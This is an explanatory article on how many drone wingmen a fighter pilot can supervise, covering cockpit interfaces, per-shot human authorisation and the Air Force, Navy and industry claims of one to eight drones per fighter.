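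Showing a drone's planned route or action can save the pilot from having to watch it. For example, a drone that is meant to attack may turn away from its target because it is circling round to attack from behind, or because it has lost the target. If the tablet reads only "turning right", the pilot has to keep watching or interrupt. One glance may be enough if the map shows the planned route.

Aerospace America reports that in February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's mission autonomy to Anduril's during a single flight and repeated the tests. The Air Force can therefore change the software without changing the aircraft. But two drones that look identical could then carry out the same order differently, so a pilot's past experience may not be enough to predict what a drone will do.

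If giving an order takes five seconds, reading the acknowledgement takes one, and two later status checks take two seconds each, the pilot spends ten seconds on each order even when nothing goes wrong. If a correction adds another six seconds, a pilot who gives each of two drones a new order every minute and has to correct half of those orders spends 26 seconds of every minute on the tablet.

### Looking down, gloves and hard turns

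TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that General Atomics and Lockheed Martin have questioned whether tablets are a good long-term choice, especially for pilots who fly alone.

A pilot reading a tablet on the thigh or beside the canopy has to look away from the outside world and the main displays. At 500 knots, a fighter travels about 770 metres during a three-second glance, and two aircraft flying towards each other at that speed close 1.5 kilometres. In McMullen and Grass's experiment, pilots followed their leader less closely while supervising drones from a tablet, although a routine sensor task affected most of them about as much.

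The pilot also has to match the tablet's map to the fighter's own displays. If the tablet always shows north at the top and the radar display shows the direction of flight at the top, an object on the left of one screen is on the right of the other when the jet flies south. In a study by Hurault and colleagues, aircrew did no better than guessing at a similar task before training.

Gloves make small buttons harder to hit, and many touchscreens don't respond to gloves unless the fingertips are conductive. Larger buttons help, but fewer of them fit on the screen, so the pilot may have to go through more menus.

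Hard turns are a more serious problem. At seven times the force of gravity, a head and helmet that weigh 7 kilograms feel like 49. A pilot who is looking down when the turn begins may struggle to look up again. Pilots also normally keep one hand on the stick and the other on the throttle, and must let go of one to touch the tablet. A tablet is therefore hardest to use while the pilot is dodging a missile, which may be when the pilot most needs to give the drones new orders.

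Tablets are still useful for early tests because engineers can change a tablet's software without rebuilding the cockpit. John Clark, who then led Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, said in 2024 that a touch-based interface "may be the fastest way to begin experimentation", but might not be the final answer.

A built-in display could put the drones, the radar picture and the known threats on one map, as the Munich simulator does. But the Munich displays are also touchscreens, so a pilot would have much the same trouble using them in a hard turn. A small cursor switch on the stick or throttle would let the pilot select an object without reaching for the screen, though it would probably be slower than touch in calm flight.

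With a helmet display, pilots would not need to look down. Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, reports that BAE Systems has unveiled one meant to turn fighter pilots into "one-person command centers". Such a display can show a drone's symbol wherever the pilot is looking. But too many symbols could hide a real aircraft, and the pilot still needs some other way to give the order.

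Pilots can speak an order without looking at a screen, but those in Andrews's study had to repeat about one in eight spoken orders. In hard turns, pilots also tense their muscles and take short, forced breaths to avoid blacking out, which would probably make their speech harder for software to recognize.

Touch cues are better suited to alerts. A vibration on the left or right of the seat could warn the pilot that a drone on that side needs a response. Few other cockpit tasks rely on touch in this way, so the cue would interfere little with them. However, vibrations can convey only a few distinct messages, and a pilot might miss one in a shaking aircraft. The pilot would still need a display or a voice to find out what the request was.

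### Permission for every shot

Better controls can speed up a decision, but the pilot still has to make it. In Eglin's tests, the software needed permission before every simulated shot, even when it had been trained to fight by trial and error. Officers on the 2026 panel linked this practice to Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and said that operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release of weapons. The directive's 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is less specific than approval of each shot, so future rules could differ from those tested.

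Under the tested rule, the pilot has a minimum amount of work that delegation cannot remove. The drones can take over navigation, formation flying, the search for targets and the approach to a firing position. Even if they did all of this perfectly, the pilot would still have to make one decision per shot:

minimum share of time = drones × shots per drone × seconds per decision / seconds in the fight

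Trained aircrew in Hurault and colleagues' experiment took about six seconds to answer one question about an image. A pilot who is asked for permission to fire has to check at least that the target is hostile and that no friendly aircraft is in danger, so ten seconds is a reasonable guess. In an invented two-minute fight in which each drone asks to fire twice, the minimum grows like this:

| Drones | Requests | Time spent on permission | Share of the fight |
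|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 s | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 40 s | 33% |
| 4 | 8 | 80 s | 67% |
| 6 | 12 | 120 s | 100% |

Supervising four drones would bring the pilot close to the 70 per cent limit, even without flying the aircraft or answering the radio. If flying, the radio and the pilot's own weapons took up half of the two minutes, 24 seconds would remain under the limit, enough for the two requests from one drone.

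More capable drones could make the problem worse. If they reached their firing positions twice as fast, the pilot would have only one minute to make the same eight decisions, which is not enough time. A drone might then miss its chance to fire while waiting for the pilot's decision.

Designers can shorten the decisions without breaking the rule. If the eight requests include two for each of four targets, and the pilot needs only four seconds for the second because the target's identity is already clear, the total falls from 80 seconds to 56. A battle manager could also answer some of the requests, but this would divide the work between two people without reducing it.

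Letting the drones attack anything hostile within a certain area would save much more time, but the pilot would no longer approve each shot. The pilot also cannot safely skip the checks and rely on the tablet's recommendation, because people in CAE's simulator identified fewer targets correctly when they were given bad advice.

The decisions may also take longer with real weapons, because a pilot who knows that a mistake could kill someone may reasonably want to check again. The combat tasks in the F-22 pilot's October flight were simulated, although 曾 reports that the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile earlier in 2026.

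### Working controls and manageable workload

These flights showed that the radios, computers and software could work together well enough for an F-22 pilot to send an order and a drone to carry it out. The F-15 pilot from Eglin told the panel that creating AI agents had been easier than connecting them to older aircraft and data links, whose requirements were written before anyone planned for autonomy.

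But the pilot could have completed the flight with plenty of attention to spare or with hardly any. A demonstration may also create less workload than combat. For example, the pilot is likely to know the plan in advance, and the team can stop if something goes wrong.

To measure how much work the drones add, researchers would need to compare flights with and without them. They could collect workload ratings and also count missed radio calls, late reactions to missile warnings and wrongly approved shots. A late reaction to a missile would be a bad sign even if the drones destroyed every target.

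Deliberately overloading a pilot in a real jet would be dangerous, so researchers would have to look for the limit in a simulator. Flights with fewer drones could then help show whether hard turns, gloves and real radio traffic lower that limit.

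## The claimed number, from one drone per fighter to eight

US officials and companies have publicly suggested anything from one to eight drones per fighter. These sound like rival answers to one question, but the people who gave them were counting different things:

- the ratio: how many drones the air force buys or assigns for each crewed fighter
- the link limit: how many drones the fighter's computers and radios can send orders to
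- the quiet limit: how many drones a pilot can supervise when nothing threatens the fighter
- the attack limit: how many drones a pilot can supervise while under attack

Suppose an air force buys 200 drones for 100 fighters, or two for each fighter, and each fighter's radio can handle eight. On the way to the target, flying and talking on the radio take 30 per cent of the pilot's time, and each drone takes another 10 per cent. If the pilot should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, he or she can supervise four drones. When enemy aircraft attack, the fighter takes 60 per cent of the pilot's time and each drone needs 20 per cent, because there is more to decide. The pilot can't properly supervise even one, and the drones have to carry on with their last orders. The correct number for the same pilot in the same jet could therefore be two, eight, four or none, depending on whether it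 counts the drones bought, the drones the radio can handle, or the drones the pilot can supervise on the way to the target or under attack.

A fleet's ratio of drones to fighters can differ from the ratio in the air. If 60 of the fighters and 150 of the drones are ready to fly on a given day, there are 2.5 drones for each fighter.

### The Air Force's figures

In September 2022, the Air Force hoped a pilot might take up to five drones into battle, according to The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*. General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, which provides the service's fighter units, expected pilots to find the right number by experiment. He pointed out that early military fliers had learned the same way that groups of four worked well.

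Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACC Boss* reports that the following March, Kelly proposed starting with one drone doing one job, such as jamming, and then adding a second with a different job. He could imagine two per fighter being the right number at some point, or eventually three. He said success would depend on the "processing power and bandwidth" of both the aircraft and the pilot.

Kelly also thought that armed drones could be five to 20 years away. But little more than three years later, in July 2026, Defense News reported that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 missile without a live warhead.

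On the day Kelly spoke, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced the planning figure of two. As Rosenberg sets out in *Aiming high*, two drones for each of 200 planned new fighters and 300 F-35s make a total of 1,000. Kendall wanted planners to have a number for working out training, maintenance and unit organisation. He told reporters it was "somewhat arbitrary" and that the final ratio would depend on what the technology could support.

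Rosenberg (2024) reports in *AFA 2024* that by September 2024 Kendall was saying he had started with a range of three to five drones per crewed aircraft, but that "we're talking about bigger numbers than that now". The War Zone's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated* quotes him at greater length, recalling a conversation with his programme manager about how many drones a crewed aircraft could control. He did not say how high the number had gone or what had changed his mind.

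In the same remarks, Kendall insisted that armed drones stay under "tight control" through direct radio links, and said any drone that lost contact should return to base. If tight control means the pilot must make more decisions for each drone, a pilot could supervise fewer of them.

Trevithick reports that the Air Force plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032, but that it is unclear how many the service now expects one person to manage. Five hundred drones would be one for each of the 500 fighters in Kendall's original calculation, though the Air Force could still give some fighters several by sending others without any.

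### Six, seven and eight

A Mitchell Institute paper from late 2022 suggested six or seven drones per fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. The magazine does not name the paper or explain how the institute reached the figure. The paper is probably Penney's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022), which the institute published that October. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argued for buying drones in large numbers, but warned that pilots would not find them useful if managing them interfered with the pilots' main job.

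The highest figure comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 and the F-22. In September 2024, the company showed reporters a control station for linking these fighters to drones. John Clark of its Skunk Works division said the station would help a pilot work with "four to eight" drones while flying the fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. In October, the magazine reported that Lockheed was investing in control of up to eight drones.

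Three months later, on a January 2025 call with investors, Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said, "We can already control out of an F-35 up to 8 autonomous drones." He added that the company had shown this to the Secretary of the Air Force a few months earlier. According to *Earnings call transcript*, he was answering an analyst who had asked whether Lockheed could keep building 156 F-35s a year if the US government bought fewer, and he offered the eight drones as one reason to expect strong demand.

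Taiclet also said the F-35 was suitable because it had a processor about ten times as powerful as the old one, more data storage and a better network connection. These features help determine the link limit, but he did not say how busy the pilot would be with eight drones.

Lockheed Martin's own account of its 2024 demonstrations, *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance*, is more modest. It describes controlling one drone in flight with hardware and software designed for future F-35 tests. It separately describes a tablet that lets a pilot in a single-seat cockpit direct "multiple drones", but gives no number and no measure of workload. Taiclet said some of the company's related work was classified, so Lockheed may have better evidence than it has published.

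The number of drones a fighter can link to also depends on which radio it uses. According to The War Zone, an F-35 could reach drones through Link 16, a widely used military data link, but this would make both aircraft easier to detect. The F-35's stealthier link avoids much of that risk but can't communicate directly with other types of link. A fighter might therefore be able to communicate with eight drones in a demonstration but fewer in defended airspace.

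Lockheed has a commercial interest in a high number, since the claim of eight could help it sell both fighters and drones. The Air Force had not chosen Lockheed's drone for the first round of CCA purchases, and the company planned to bid in the second. Taiclet told investors that Skunk Works was working on "both the parent and the child", meaning the fighter and the drone.

### The case for larger numbers

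The best argument for larger numbers came from Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design. In January 2025, he said the service had expected small ratios, but "it's bigger than we thought". He said tests and simulations had shown that pilots needed only "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in" to reduce their workload enough to use the drones effectively. The ratio was classified.

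Simple software could be enough if the drone's job is simple. MeriTalk reports that in the same talk, Kunkel described wanting a "truck that had extra missiles" beside his own jet, and said that much of the CCA's role at the time was to add such mass to the fight. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe called a drone an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. An F-35 pilot would take charge of one in the air and tell it to fly in formation at a preset spacing.

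With drones like these, the pilot's work depends more on the number of shots than on the number of drones. A pilot who attacks four targets with two missiles each has eight shots to authorise, whether two drones carry the missiles or eight do. The software can choose which drone fires. Extra drones give the pilot more missiles and some spares, but few extra decisions.

Kunkel also had more evidence than outsiders do. By November 2022, F-22 and F-35 pilots and air battle managers had used simulated drones to intercept enemy aircraft and fire missiles. The Air Force could have learned a good deal about which tasks to automate in the more than two years of work that followed.

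Practice may help too. At a panel in February 2026, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, described how pilots reacted to the control display. At first they wanted to see all the information and control every detail. After seeing the drones do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave broader orders. If this is typical, experiments that test pilots on the same day they learn to use the drones may underestimate how many they could eventually supervise.

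In July 2026 Kendall, by then out of office, said that in simulated battles pilots with CCAs were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters. He published no data, and winning does not show that the workload was manageable. In Andrews's model, the drones improved the results but also added to the pilot's workload.

But an air force might reasonably care more about winning than about workload. A pilot who supervises five of eight drones well and neglects the other three could still do better than one who supervises two perfectly. This argument is stronger when a neglected drone stays in formation, carrying its missiles, than when it is far ahead, where neglect could mean losing the drone or missing a target that nobody else can reach.

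The US Navy has had F-35 pilots control simulated drones in its Joint Simulation Environment, a set of cockpit simulators inside domed screens in Maryland. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* says the pilots controlled "multiple CCA" with touchscreen tablets while fighting complex threats. Defense News reported the trials in January 2026 in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*. The trials were close to the planned job because the pilots also had to fly a fighter and fight an enemy. But the Navy did not give the number of drones or any workload results, so the trials support the general idea that a pilot can supervise several drones, but not any particular number.

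The simulators would be a good place to find one. According to NAVAIR, pilots can fly more missions in them in a week than on outdoor ranges in a year. The Navy also planned to add the F/A-18E/F, the EA-18G and the E-2D to the simulators in fiscal year 2026. These aircraft have crews of one, two or five, so researchers could compare a pilot working alone with crews who share the drones.

The Air Force has good reason to keep its number secret, because an enemy who knew how many drones a pilot could manage could try to create more problems at once than the pilot could handle. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the simulated pilots were under attack, how much they had practised or how many drones they lost track of. Kunkel was also not neutral, because his job in 2022 had included getting the programme funded.

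### The case for caution

Thirteen months after Kunkel's statement, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, said on the panel with Helfrich that the cognitive burden of managing other aircraft in the formation was "quite high." He expected it to fall as the autonomy advanced.

Jensen's admission is more credible because he was enthusiastic about the drones and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He based it on "what we're seeing so far", but gave no measurements and did not say how many drones were involved. He was describing early work, so the burden may already have fallen.

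In December 2026, General Cropsey warned that the amount of information was already overwhelming operators in general, and that pilots risked "drowning" in data once the Air Force connected everything, "if we're not careful". He did not report a test in which CCAs had overloaded a pilot. He said decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be largely intuitive to a person in the heat of battle.

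By that standard, raising the link limit could make the pilot's job harder. The processor and network connection that Taiclet praised would let an F-35 receive more data from more drones, and somebody or something would have to reduce that data to a few simple choices.

Penney gives a more specific reason to expect trouble under attack. Flight leaders can hand a whole problem to a wingman they trust, but they have to give an inexperienced one exact orders, which is hard work because they must watch the other aircraft closely and think for its pilot.

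A drone is most likely to need exact orders when it meets something its software does not recognise. But Penney points out that the pilot also most needs to hand over work when surprised. A pilot who comfortably supervises six drones with broad orders in a quiet phase could suddenly have to give several of them detailed orders. Testing the drones only in situations they handle well would miss this problem.

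Jensen also expected control of a drone to pass between people, with perhaps dozens interacting with it during a mission. Brigadier General David Epperson, head of the Air Force Warfare Center, said on the same panel that the service was still using wargames to work out the mix of drones and crewed aircraft. He warned against picturing a normal formation of four in which drones replace three of the pilots. If two fighters share eight drones, the average is four per pilot, but one pilot might have to supervise all eight for a few minutes while the other escapes a missile.

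### What each person was counting

Most of the speakers did not say which quantity they meant, so some of these assignments are judgements based on their wording and evidence.

| Who and when | Number of drones | What it counts | What stands behind it in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Institute, 2022 | 6 or 7 | Ratio | A suggestion in a policy paper |
| Kelly, 2023 | 1, later 2 or 3 | Quiet limit | A proposed order of testing |
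| Kendall, 2023 | 2 | Ratio | A planning assumption |
| Kendall, 2024 | 3 to 5, then more | Link limit | A conversation with his programme manager |
| Clark, 2024 | 4 to 8 | Quiet limit | The purpose of a control station |
| Taiclet, 2025 | Up to 8 | Link limit | A company demonstration |
| Kunkel, 2025 | Classified | Quiet limit | Unpublished tests and simulations |
| Navy, reported 2026 | "Multiple" | Attack limit | A simulator demonstration |
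| Jensen, 2026 | None given | Quiet limit | Early experience with drones |
| Cropsey, 2026 | None given | Attack limit | A general warning |

Kendall's later range is the hardest to interpret, because he was talking about how many drones an aircraft could control. That could include the pilot's limits, but he mentioned radio links and not workload. Kunkel's simulations may have included attacks on the fighter, in which case his classified number could be a limit for a pilot under attack. The Navy's pilots fought an enemy, but "multiple" could mean two, and the Navy did not say whether they could have managed more. None of these people publicly gave a number for a pilot under attack.

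These claims are therefore largely compatible. An F-35 could be able to send orders to eight drones, as Taiclet says, even if the drones' reports might overwhelm the pilot, as Cropsey says. Kendall's planning figure of two contradicts neither claim. The optimists and the cautious also agree that a person should authorise attacks and that the pilot's part has to be simple. Jensen and Cropsey both gave the smartphone as their model of that simplicity.

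Kunkel and Jensen seem to disagree about how far autonomy has come. Kunkel said that simple autonomy had already made larger ratios workable, while Jensen was waiting for more advanced autonomy to reduce a high pilot workload. They may have had different jobs for the drones in mind. A pilot whose drones follow along with extra missiles has few decisions to make about them, but one who sends them ahead to search or jam has to track where each one is and what it has found.

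The drones' jobs are likely to become more varied. Kendall said in July 2026 that the first CCAs were all weapon carriers, and that later ones could add sensors and possibly electronic warfare. The Air Force Research Laboratory's early results were not enough to determine whether specialised drones are harder to supervise. If they are, a ratio that worked for weapon carriers could be too high for later drones.
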